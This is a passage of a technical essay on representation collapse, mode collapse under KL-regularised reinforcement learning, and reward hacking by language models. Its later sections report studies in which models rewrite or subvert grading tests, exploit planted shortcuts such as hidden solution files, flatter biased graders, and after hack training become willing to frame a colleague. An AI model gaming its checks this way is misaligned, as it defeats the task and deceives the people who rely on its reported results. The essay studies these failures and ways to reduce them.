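Yao and colleagues saw the same two stages when they trained real networks with learnable labels on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Training accuracy rose quickly and then declined, while the loss kept falling. An experimenter who stopped training at peak accuracy would have recorded a run that avoided collapse.

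They then added a predictor, a matrix W that acts on both examples and labels, and applied stop-gradient to the targets. This leaves the loss landscape as it was and changes only the updates. Training can now stop when three conditions hold for every class:

- Wu = vᵢ for the ordinary examples.
- Ws equals the average label, v̄, for the shared ones.
- Wvᵢ equals the average of all the examples paired with label i, or (1 − r)u + rs.

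Multiplying the last condition by W and substituting the other two gives W²vᵢ = (1 − r)vᵢ + rv̄. Averaging this over the classes and subtracting the result leaves

W²(vᵢ − v̄) = (1 − r)(vᵢ − v̄).

The labels can therefore stay apart along any direction that W² multiplies by exactly 1 − r, if their average along it is zero. With r = 0.19, W multiplies such a direction by 0.9 or −0.9. The shared examples still match no label, so the loss is positive, and shrinking all the vectors together would lower it. Stop-gradient removes the gradient terms that would shrink them. Yao and colleagues prove that, with those terms restored, the labels must coincide at every stationary point if r is above zero.

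Their proof assumes that W has no zero eigenvalues, and it doesn't show that training reaches a separated solution. In simulations with stop-gradient, the labels usually stayed apart. After 100,000 steps, the eigenvalues of W² were near 1 and 1 − r, as predicted, though some were near 0. In a single run of 200 passes on the handwritten digits, stop-gradient kept accuracy high and the labels separate, but the loss was higher than in the run without it. Yao and colleagues warn that random batches could still cause a longer run to collapse, and their theory leaves out weight decay and momentum.

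### Making collapse score worse

The alternative is to change the loss. Contrastive methods add a term that pushes the representations of different images apart. Ziyin and colleagues analyzed this term's effect near the collapsed point of a linear encoder. Let w be a small weight along a direction in which the images have variance a and the alterations add variance c. In InfoNCE, a standard contrastive loss, matching the views adds cw² to the loss, and pushing different images apart subtracts (a + c)w². The net change is −aw², so the loss falls as w grows from zero, however strong the alterations are.

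SimCLR, a widely used method, has a slightly different loss that leaves a remainder of cw²/N, where N is the number of images. In principle, this remainder allows a direction to collapse, but only if c is at least N times a. Weight decay of strength γ makes collapse easier by relaxing the condition to c/N + γ ≥ a.

Fixing the length of the representations does not by itself prevent collapse. If the encoder can add a constant, it can set every weight to zero and meet the length requirement with the constant alone, which gives every input the same representation. SimSiam normalises its outputs and still collapsed without stop-gradient.

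In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) use neither stop-gradient nor moving averages. Their loss has one term for matching the views and another, SIGReg, that compares the representations in each batch with a standard normal distribution in every dimension. To limit computation, SIGReg projects the batch onto random directions and tests whether each set of projections looks normal. A constant representation projects to a single point in every direction, so it gets a large penalty. They report that their largest model trained stably and that a linear classifier on a LeJEPA encoder reached 79% on ImageNet.

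A penalty of this kind makes collapse suboptimal only if its weight is large enough. We can see this by dropping the predictor from the two-number model and adding a simpler penalty on the variance of the representation:

L = 0.25w² + λ(w² − 1)².

For λ up to 0.125, the collapsed point, w = 0, is still the global minimum. At λ = 0.5, the minimum is at w² = 0.75 and w = 0 is a local maximum. Ziyin and colleagues give the same explanation for why VICReg, a method with a variance penalty, collapsed when the penalty's weight was small.

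The penalty must also detect partial collapse, in which the representations vary in some dimensions but not others. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, tested SIGReg on batches of 256 representations with 64 dimensions. They confined each batch to fewer dimensions, then adjusted it to minimize the penalty. Every batch confined to 48 dimensions passed SIGReg, as did 90% of those confined to 32.

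The reason is sampling noise. When a batch uses only r of d dimensions, its variance differs between random directions, and the size of this effect is

2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)).

For 48 of 64 dimensions, this is about 0.010. Chance variation in a batch of 256 is nearly as large, at about 2/256, or 0.008. Testing more directions doesn't help, because neither number depends on how many are tested. With a batch of 1,024, chance variation falls to 0.002, and SIGReg rejected the 48-dimensional batches.

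Das and Chaudhari built these batches deliberately, but they also found that LeJEPA's trained representations use far fewer dimensions than available. Their replacement penalty compares the angles between representations and detects the missing dimensions at the smaller batch size. On ImageNet, it matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer passes over the data, and its final accuracy was 1.8 points higher.

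### How each kind of remedy fails

With stop-gradient or a moving average, collapse still minimizes the stated loss, so these methods work only while the updates steer training away from it. An experimenter can check this by removing the stop-gradient from a successfully trained SimSiam model and continuing to train. In the two-number model, doing this makes w shrink to zero.

Such a remedy can also stop working without a change to the settings. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) describes a run in which an encoder learned to match the last layer of its own moving average. The loss fell steadily throughout, but from around epoch 1,000 both accuracy and the effective number of dimensions dropped sharply. As the encoder lost information, its moving average lost it too, and the targets became easier to match. Matching several layers instead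 of one prevented the collapse.

When the objective includes a penalty on collapse, a falling loss is better evidence that the representation is still informative, provided the penalty detects the kind of collapse in question. But training still has to reach the better solution. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only the landscape, and that a large learning rate with small batches might still lead to a collapsed saddle. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) combines a moving average with a penalty on collapse. Without the moving average, the model needed a stronger penalty to leave the collapsed state in which it began.

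The remedy that prevents collapse more reliably doesn't always give the best model. *GURU* (2026) describes a system for engineering and operations that includes a model for assessing orbital collision risk. Training runs that relied on a moving average alone often collapsed, while runs with SIGReg generally did not, but the model with the best score was trained with a moving average.

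## Does reinforcement learning lose variety because of its objective?

Reinforcement learning can make a language model more accurate while narrowing the range of answers it gives. A question may have several correct solutions, and a model that once produced all of them may end up producing only one as the probability of the others shrinks towards zero.

Much of this training now uses verifiable rewards, where a program scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A common measure of variety is pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a frequent pattern in which pass@1 rises while pass@k falls. *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) describes a milder one, in which pass@1 improves reliably but pass@k often fails to keep up.

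Suppose a model answers one question correctly 50% of the time and another 2% of the time. Averaged over the two questions, its pass@1 is 26% and its pass@100 is about 93%. If training changes the two success rates to 95% and 0.1%, pass@1 rises to about 48%, but pass@100 falls to about 55%, because the model now rarely solves the second question even in 100 attempts.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

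The usual objective adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is normally the model before this stage of training. A policy π is here the set of probabilities π(y) that the model gives to its possible answers y. With reward R and penalty strength β, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y)R(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

To find its optimum, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for R(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

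J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is largest when π = π*. So π* is the only optimum. For any two answers A and B, Z cancels:

π*(A)/π*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × exp((R(A) − R(B))/β).

If A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's and β = 0.01, the last factor is exp(10), or about 22,000. If the rewards are equal, the factor is 1 for every β, so the two answers keep the ratio they had in the reference policy. If the ratio between equally rewarded answers does drift, something other than this objective must be causing it.

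A KL penalty keeps a nonzero probability on every answer the reference policy can give. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes from this that the penalty prevents collapse, but a nonzero probability can be too small to matter. If answers A and B were equally likely at first, a factor of 22,000 means the model would give B about once for every 22,000 times it gave A.

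### When a concentrated policy is optimal

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common settings make a concentrated policy optimal, so a better optimiser can't prevent the loss of variety. They describe 0.001 as a commonly used value for β, the weight on the KL penalty. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 between two outputs changes the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy by a factor of about 10⁴³.

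They checked the formula on small problems. In one, the policy could choose between two good regions. The first had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 in the reference policy, while the second had a reward of 1 but a log-probability of only −5.95. According to the formula, the two should be equally likely at

β = (1 − 0.75)/(5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.13.

As predicted, the trained policy put more probability on the region that was more likely under the reference policy at β = 0.15, and on the region with the higher reward at β = 0.10. In another problem, two answers had equal rewards, but one was 15 times as likely as the other under the reference policy, and this ratio was the same after training.

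GX-Chen and colleagues count both results as collapse. When the good answers earn equal rewards, the model keeps the imbalance among them that the reference policy already had. The objective favours more concentration than that only when their rewards are unequal.

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), corrects the imbalance by raising the reward of good answers that the reference policy rarely gives. It picks one good answer z as an anchor, usually the one most likely under the reference policy, and gives every other good answer y the reward

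R(z) + β[ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)].

Substituting this into the formula for π* makes all good answers equally likely. The change can be very small. If the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.4 and B 0.3, the bonus for B at β = 0.01 is only about 0.003.

GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased both variety and quality in language models and in models that generate molecules. MARA changes the optimum, so these results show that doing so can change how varied the trained model is, but they can't show that the original models had reached their own optimum.

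The direction of the KL divergence may matter too. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that variety depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, whereas Li and colleagues argue that the choice of divergence is a neglected way to preserve it. Reversing the penalty to KL(π_ref ‖ π) changes the optimum to

π(y) = β π_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Take two answers that are equally likely at first, with rewards of 1 and 0.9. At β = 0.01, the better answer ends up about 20 times as likely as the other, compared with 22,000 times under the usual penalty. (The same β need not mean the same strength for both penalties.) With equal rewards, however, both penalties preserve the reference ratio. If changing the divergence helps there, it must do so through the path of training or the limits of the model.

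### Can the optimum explain a falling pass@k?

With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula also gives the success rate of the best policy. If the reference model answers a question correctly with probability a, the optimum does so with probability

a exp(1/β)/(1 − a + a exp(1/β)).

This success rate is higher than a for every positive β when a is between 0 and 1. For the question that the model solved 2% of the time, β = 0.5 would raise the success rate to about 13%. A higher success rate on each question means a higher pass@k for every k. Removing the penalty doesn't change this conclusion, because the best policy would then always be correct.

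So if pass@k on the training questions falls below that of the original model, either training has not reached the optimum or the model can't represent it. On new questions, the model may also have failed to generalise. The objective can explain why correct answers lack variety, but not why the model stops solving a question.

### Does expected return cause the loss by itself?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that maximising expected reward, the part of the objective before the penalty, makes collapse inevitable, even between answers with equal rewards. They argue that this happens regardless of exploration, regularisation or the optimisation algorithm.

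Their theorem assumes that the policy uses softmax, which turns trainable numbers called logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i)/Σ exp(z_k).

If r̄ is the average reward under the current policy, gradient flow on expected reward gives dz_i/dt = p_i(r_i − r̄), and therefore

d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i(r_i − r̄) − p_j(r_j − r̄).

The update to each answer is multiplied by that answer's probability, so if two answers have the same above-average reward, the more likely one gets the larger update and its lead grows.

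The equation is correct, but we can check whether the drift comes from the objective by optimizing the same objective in different coordinates. Suppose answers A and B have reward 1 and answer C has reward 0, with starting probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The expected reward is 1 − p_C, so it doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided between A and B.

For both correct answers, r − r̄ = p_C. The softmax equations are then

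dz_A/dt = p_A p_C  and  dz_B/dt = p_B p_C.

Dividing one by the other gives dz_A/dz_B = exp(z_A)/exp(z_B), which means that

exp(−z_B) − exp(−z_A)

stays constant, much like s² − d² in the camera tie. The sum of the three logits is constant too, and together these two facts determine the path. The ratio of A to B rises from 1.33 at the start to about 2.6 when the expected reward reaches 0.99, and to 10 when it reaches 0.9997.

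In this example the ratio grows without limit, so softmax training eventually collapses. But the ratio grows much more slowly than the exponential rate Sinha and colleagues describe, because the updates shrink as the wrong answer disappears. It reaches 2.6 after about 67 units of time, 10 after about 2,200 and 100 after about 240,000.

The ratio of A to B can drift further on harder questions. If the initial probabilities are 0.04, 0.03 and 0.93, the ratio again starts at 1.33 but reaches about 9 by the time the expected reward is 0.99.

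Now let the probabilities be proportional to squared parameters, p_i = u_i²/Σu_k². Gradient flow keeps the sum of squares constant. If that sum is 1, the equation for the ratio becomes

d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = 4(r_i − r_j).

The right-hand side is zero for equal rewards, so the ratio stays at 1.33. Sinha and colleagues write in their abstract that the log-ratio changes linearly with the reward difference. That description fits these coordinates, where the ratio between equally good answers doesn't change, better than it fits softmax.

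Training could also adjust the probabilities directly while keeping their sum at 1. It would then raise the probabilities of A and B by equal amounts, so their ratio would fall.

| What training adjusts | What stays constant | A/B at reward 0.99 | A/B in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax logits | exp(−z_B) − exp(−z_A) | 2.6 | Grows without limit |
| Squared parameters | p_A/p_B | 1.33 | 1.33 |
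| The probabilities themselves | p_A − p_B | 1.22 | 1.22 |

The objective is the same function of the probabilities in every row. It gives the same value to every way of dividing probability between A and B, so the coordinates determine which division training reaches. The starting point also matters, because softmax would favor B if B started with more probability than A.

Sinha and colleagues' argument is stronger when the rewards differ even slightly, because expected reward is then highest when the policy always gives the single best answer, whichever coordinates are used. Many of the problems they have in mind, such as finding molecules of comparable quality, have these slight differences in reward.

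### A defence of the claim, and the proposed remedy

Sinha and colleagues' best reply is that language models use softmax, so the drift affects them even if other coordinates would avoid it. Small differences between the starting probabilities are also unavoidable, and expected reward has no term that restores the balance. Even with squared parameters, random sampling can move the ratio of the probabilities in either direction, and nothing corrects it. Changing the objective is therefore a reasonable remedy when rewards are tied. The paper's title is less cautious than its summary of claims, where Sinha and colleagues write that probability-weighted updates "contribute to collapse" when rewards are equal.

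This reply does not show that collapse is inevitable under every optimisation algorithm, and it does not extend to training with a KL penalty. If the starting policy in the three-answer example is also the reference policy, softmax training first pushes the ratio above 1.33, but the optimum is still at 1.33, and gradient flow eventually returns to it.

Their remedy, inverse probability scaling (IPS), divides each answer's reward by that answer's current probability. The gradient calculation treats the divisor as a constant. The stated value of the new objective is

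Σ p_i × (r_i/p_i) = Σ r_i,

which is the same for every policy that gives each answer some probability. As with stop-gradient in SimSiam, the updates don't follow the slope of the stated value. They follow

dz_i/dt = r_i − p_i Σ r_k,

which is the slope of a different function, Σ r_i ln p_i. That function is highest when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, all correct answers become equally likely, which is also one of the tied optima of expected reward. With graded rewards, IPS gives up some expected reward, since an answer with half the reward still gets half the probability.

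Sinha and colleagues added IPS to GRPO, a widely used training method that samples a group of answers to each question and compares their rewards. They trained a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, on puzzles with several valid answers and counted how many of those answers appeared in its samples. All the runs included a KL penalty.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with IPS |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-and-effect graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
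| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean rules | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The rewards here were 0 or 1, so a model could cover every valid answer without losing any reward. But the comparison includes only trained models, so it doesn't show how much variety GRPO removed and how much was missing from the start. IPS also depends on estimating each answer's probability from its frequency in the group. With groups of 4 instead of 16, recovery on the graph task was only 17.6%.

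In a smaller experiment on a grid, 35 paths led to outcome A and 7 to outcome B, and both earned the same reward. GRPO found both outcomes early in training but ended up reaching A nearly every time, even with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for being less predictable. If the bonus applies to whole paths, the best policy makes all 42 rewarded paths equally likely, so it reaches A 83% of the time and B 17%. The trained policy reached A more often than that, which suggests that the objective was not the whole cause of the collapse. This is not conclusive, because implementations often apply the bonus one step at a time, which may change the best policy.

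With IPS, the two outcomes stayed about equally common. But the policy still narrowed to a few paths for each outcome, because IPS adjusts only for how often an outcome occurs, not for which path led to it.

### When the ideal policy is outside the model family

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the same tie. With rewards of 0 and 1, any mixture of correct answers has the highest possible expected reward. Adding a KL penalty with weight β breaks the tie. As β goes to zero, the optimal policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the original model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. The filtered model is always correct and preserves the ratios between the original probabilities of correct answers.

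A real model may not be able to represent the filtered model, in which case the best policy depends on which policies it can represent. When β is small, the objective gives correctness much more weight than closeness to the original model. A limited model can easily be correct by memorising a few correct answers, so Dymetman argues that lowering β pushes training towards collapse.

Dymetman tested this on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence was correct if its first and last tokens matched, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The original model was correct about 35% of the time. The trained model generated each token from only the one before it, so it had no access to the first token when generating the last. He calculated every gradient exactly, which rules out sampling noise. The table below includes entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are.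 The filtered model's entropy was about 2.0.

| β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%) |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

Dymetman points out that a model with the same restriction could have come much closer to the filtered model. But the closest such model by KL divergence was correct only about 39% of the time, so at a small β it scores far below the collapsed policy on the objective as written. To be a useful comparison, a solution has to be correct nearly every time.

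A policy that always copies the previous token is such a solution. It produces only 000, 111 and 222, which are all correct, and it can give them the same relative probabilities as the original model did. Its KL divergence from the original model is then ln(1/q), where q is the total probability that the original model gave to the three sequences. For a policy that always produces 000, q is the probability of that sequence alone, so the divergence is larger. Both policies are always correct, so the one that produces three sequences scores higher on the objective.

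A model with this restriction can produce at most three different sequences if it is always correct, because the middle token has to determine the last token and hence the first. The restriction therefore explains why the model can't keep all nine correct sequences, but the fall from three to one must come from training.

In another experiment, Dymetman removed the restriction so that the model could represent the filtered model exactly. Training from the original model still collapsed at small β, but starting from a solution trained at a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially. Only the starting point differed, so the objective can't account for the difference. His explanation is that the strong early push towards correctness moves the model to a concentrated policy before it can get near the filtered model. The softmax drift in the three-answer example would have the same effect.

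### Exploration and loss of entropy

Narrowing may also cause further narrowing. A policy learns only from the answers it samples, so if its entropy falls early, it stops sampling answers that might have earned a reward. If so, the collapsed policy isn't optimal, and keeping its entropy up during training should raise its reward.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko et al., 2026) reports results that fit this prediction. One of its methods adjusts the advantage, which measures how much better an action did than expected, and another changes the limits on the size of each update. Models trained with these methods stayed varied throughout training, performed better at the end and were easier to train further in new environments. Their better performance is evidence that the narrower policies had missed a better solution, though the evidence would be stronger if both kinds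 of policy were scored on the original objective, including any penalties.

But poor exploration can't explain every case. In the grid experiment with 35 and 7 paths, GRPO had already found the outcome that it later stopped producing.

In an earlier paper, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner and Einhorn attribute the loss of variety to the way training calculates the advantage. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. PPO, another standard training method, raises the probability of "wedding" towards 1. Their modified rule compares each reward with the reward predicted for that word, so the updates stop once the predictions are accurate. If the two words start out equally likely, the probability of "wedding" levels off at about 62%.

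In one-step choices like this, the modified rule multiplies each starting probability by exp(R) and rescales. The result is the KL-regularised optimum with β = 1. Always saying "wedding" is the best policy for expected reward, so the rule avoids collapse by leading to a different solution.

The drawback showed up when Einhorn trained a small transformer to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO quickly learned the best strategy, alternating between cooperating and defecting. The modified rule kept a mixed strategy, but the results varied between trials and seemed to drift towards choosing at random. Commenters on the post disputed the diagnosis. One attributed the collapse to poor exploration, and another objected that some choices ought to collapse completely, such as one between saving a life and committing murder.

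## Can the same tests explain reward hacking by language models?

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designer did not want. For example, a language model that writes programs might earn full marks by rewriting the tests that grade its code. Unlike a policy that narrows to one correct answer, a policy that hacks may stop solving the task altogether.

Comparing scores is often easier for reward hacking than for other collapses, because the same grader can score both the exploit and a legitimate solution. Researchers can also vary the starting point. Rewriting the objective is harder to apply, because changing a model's instructions is not the same as changing what training rewards.

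### Does the exploit score better?

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more than human players on average.

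The human scores alone don't show whether the exploit was better, since the players may have been trying to win the race. But OpenAI also says that the agent scored more than anyone can by completing the course in the normal way. The intended solution was therefore not optimal, and a better optimiser would not have made the boat finish. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy to going in circles. The reported scores show only that circling earns more points than finishing, and some other strategy might earn more than either.

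In programming tasks, an exploit and an honest solution often earn the same reward. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small language models on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it either solved the problem or passed a weaker check. In one version, the model could write that check itself. On problems the model could solve, an honest solution and an exploit both earned 3.5 points, but only the exploit could earn full reward on the others.

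A KL penalty barely changes this. If the original model uses the exploit once in 10,000 answers, a model that always uses it has a KL divergence from the original of ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats. At a penalty strength of 0.001, the default in these runs, that subtracts only about 0.009 from the objective.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for a direct comparison. Its models had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. They could edit both the problem file and the test file, and they earned a reward of 1 if the test passed. After fine-tuning on data that included a few hacks, Qwen2.5-7B learned to hack on 85% of problems with random sampling and 96% when it always chose its most likely output. When it started without those examples, it almost never hacked and solved about 78% of the problems. The hacking model therefore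 earned more of the written reward, even though a hack was worth no more than an honest solution.

But the KL-regularised optimum would not hack everywhere, because when rewards are equal it keeps the original model's ratio of honest answers to hacks. If the original model solves a problem 30% of the time and hacks it 0.3% of the time, the optimum hacks that problem about 1% of the time. The softmax drift described for tied answers doesn't explain why hacking took over either, because it favours the answer that is more common at the start, and these models almost never hacked at first.

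A likelier explanation is that a habit learned on hard problems spreads to easy ones. Suppose the model has to hack at the same rate e on every problem, and solves 78% of the rest honestly. Its average reward is

e + 0.78(1 − e),

which is highest at e = 1. Hacking everywhere is then optimal for a model that can't tell which problems it could solve, but not for one that can.

Khalifa and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for a hack. Even with the smallest penalty, a model that always hacks earns 0.75, slightly less than the 0.78 it would earn by solving problems honestly. With all three penalties, hacking fell below 20% and honest performance recovered. This supports the view that the problem was in the reward, though on a problem the model can't solve, a hack still earns more than a failed honest attempt.

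The same pattern can occur when a language model does the grading. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments with graders biased toward features such as a certain format or self-praise. In runs where hacking appeared, the biased score kept rising while the score without the bias fell or levelled off. Training was still improving the written objective, so these runs had not simply stalled at a poor solution.

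### Tests that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes existing programming tasks and changes their tests to contradict the written specification. Any program that passes must therefore violate the specification.

Each task has two versions. The one-off version changes a single expected result, so a function that should return 4 now has to return 5. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds the contradictory one, so the function has to return both 4 and 5. Models were instructed to put the specification first and not to modify the tests, so the ideal pass rate is zero.

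The benchmark has 103 short programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues discarded any altered test that the code still passed with the original repair or with no repair. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so they could not run the same check there.

The study covered eight models available in 2025: four from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini), three Claude models (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1) and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks (3 out of 103). Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and o3 on 49%.

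An exploit scores better than an honest solution on every one of these tasks, so the score alone can't explain why GPT-5 cheated on 3% of one set and 76% of another. The models' weights stayed fixed during the tests, so the benchmark measures how already trained models behave, not what behaviour training on these tests would select.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested twelve newer models on text-based games with planted shortcuts, such as a hidden file containing the solution. The models' average hack rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In three puzzles, most models hacked more as the puzzle got harder. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite on SWE-bench, where models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier.

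Comparing the scores a model can expect from honest work and from the exploit may reconcile these results. A harder puzzle makes honest play less likely to win, so the shortcut becomes relatively more valuable. When a test is impossible to pass honestly, honest work fails at any difficulty, and a harder task mainly makes the exploit harder to carry out, since the model still has to understand the code it is subverting.

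### Changing the instructions but not the grader

Zhong and colleagues also varied the instructions while keeping the same tests. In the loosest prompt, they asked the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests. In the strictest, they told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. They forbade modifying the tests in every version.

| Model and conflicting task set | Cheating with a looser prompt | Cheating with the strictest prompt |
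|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| o3, LiveCodeBench | Above 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt didn't ask them to pass all the tests, so that request was not the main cause of the cheating. On SWE-bench, giving models a way to report an impossible task and stop reduced cheating more than the strict wording alone did. Cheating on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

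These results resemble the experiments that rewrite an objective without moving its optimum, but here the instruction changed, not the training objective. A new instruction is just another input to the same trained model, while a new training objective changes the weights and so can change the answers to every prompt. The fall from 92% to 1% shows how GPT-5 interprets a request, but not whether training rewarded hacking or missed a better solution.

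The results are compatible with either explanation. For example, training might have rewarded both passing tests and following instructions, and the strict prompt specifies which takes priority when they conflict. Roth and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the hack rate in all five models they tested, but not to zero.

### Changing the instructions during training

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions during training, so it can affect what the model learns. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) fine-tuned models on examples of unwanted behaviour, adding an instruction that asked for that behaviour, and then tested the models without the instruction.

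In one experiment, Qwen-2-7B was fine-tuned on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompt asked for programs that work only on that test (an "inoculation prompt"), the model later hacked less and solved more problems than one trained on the same programs with an ordinary prompt. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it also solved more problems than it had before fine-tuning. Inoculation prompts had similar benefits in experiments on sycophancy, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Most results come from at least five training runs.

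Inoculation keeps the example answers the same but changes the objective. With the ordinary prompt, the training loss is lowest if the model hacks in response to that prompt. With the inoculation prompt, the loss depends only on what the model does when someone asks for a hack, so a model that hacks only on request and a model that always hacks can have equal losses. The objective no longer favours hacking under ordinary prompts, and how the model generalises from its training determines which of the two it becomes.

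This makes the method sensitive to wording. In the sycophancy experiment, one instruction told the model to act as though the solution in the prompt were right. Changing its first word from "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Instructions unrelated to the unwanted behaviour also worked poorly, which suggests that using a different prompt in training is not enough. However, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites later work that attributes part of the effect to training with any fixed prompt.

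An inoculated model may still have learned the behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, studied models that had learned to write insecure code. Learning this can also make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Inoculation suppressed those answers under ordinary prompts, but telling the model that it was evil brought them back. Telling it that it writes secure code also brought them back to some degree. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the same kind of relapse under benign prompts in GPT-4.1, using eight training runs. The tie would allow this, because low training loss is weak evidence of how a model will respond to prompts that training never covered.

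In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, so an instruction that permits hacking can give it more hacks to learn from, even though the reward for each answer is unchanged. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about two exploits. Models trained with an inoculation prompt still learned to hack, but in unrelated scenarios they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to hack. Models that learned to hack without the prompt were more willing to do things like frame a colleague for a violation. Jose and Stastny mention a replication by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

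Inoculation prompting protects less consistently against hacking itself. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models trained with an inoculation prompt hacked 23% of the time under a default prompt, 45% under a prompt asking for helpfulness and 39% under a prompt against hacking. The variation of 10 to 17 points makes the ranking of these prompts uncertain, but hacking clearly persisted. Anthropic has nevertheless reported using the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*.

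### Which runs learn to hack, and when?

Training may never find a higher-scoring exploit, depending on which model it starts from. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with the same kind of reward, and only two learned to hack it through reinforcement learning alone. The other six improved at the arithmetic task.

They then fine-tuned the models that had not hacked on about 15,600 example solutions, 1.2% of which were hacks. Most of these models began to exploit the reward within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, though Llama 3.1 8B still did not. When the hacks were removed from Qwen2.5-7B's fine-tuning data, hacking stayed near zero throughout under the same reward, so the difference came from the starting model.

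The run that avoided hacking received less reward than the one that hacked, which is the reverse of a landscape trap. That run belongs in the cell of the earlier grid where collapse scores better on the objective but training doesn't lead to it.

Reinforcement learning can't reinforce an exploit the model never tries. If a hack appears once in 10,000 answers and each step samples 256 answers, the model will produce it about once every 39 steps. With 1,024 answers per step, that becomes about once every 10 steps. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that sampling more answers per problem can make hacking take over sooner.

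They collected 325 training runs and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. Onset varied between repeated runs of the same setup and changed with the learning rate and the order of the problems. A higher hacking rate before training did not always mean an earlier onset. When they used simulations to choose the order of the problems, onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders.

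However, the lower learning rate may only delay hacking, not prevent it. The reported prediction errors for that rate are exactly zero, which suggests that those runs ended without an onset. Longer runs would be needed to tell whether hacking would eventually take over.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) made that check in another setting in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Training on easier problems had led to less hacking after 400 steps. Hacking rates were almost the same when they extended the runs to 800 steps, so the easier problems had probably done more than slow the hacking down.

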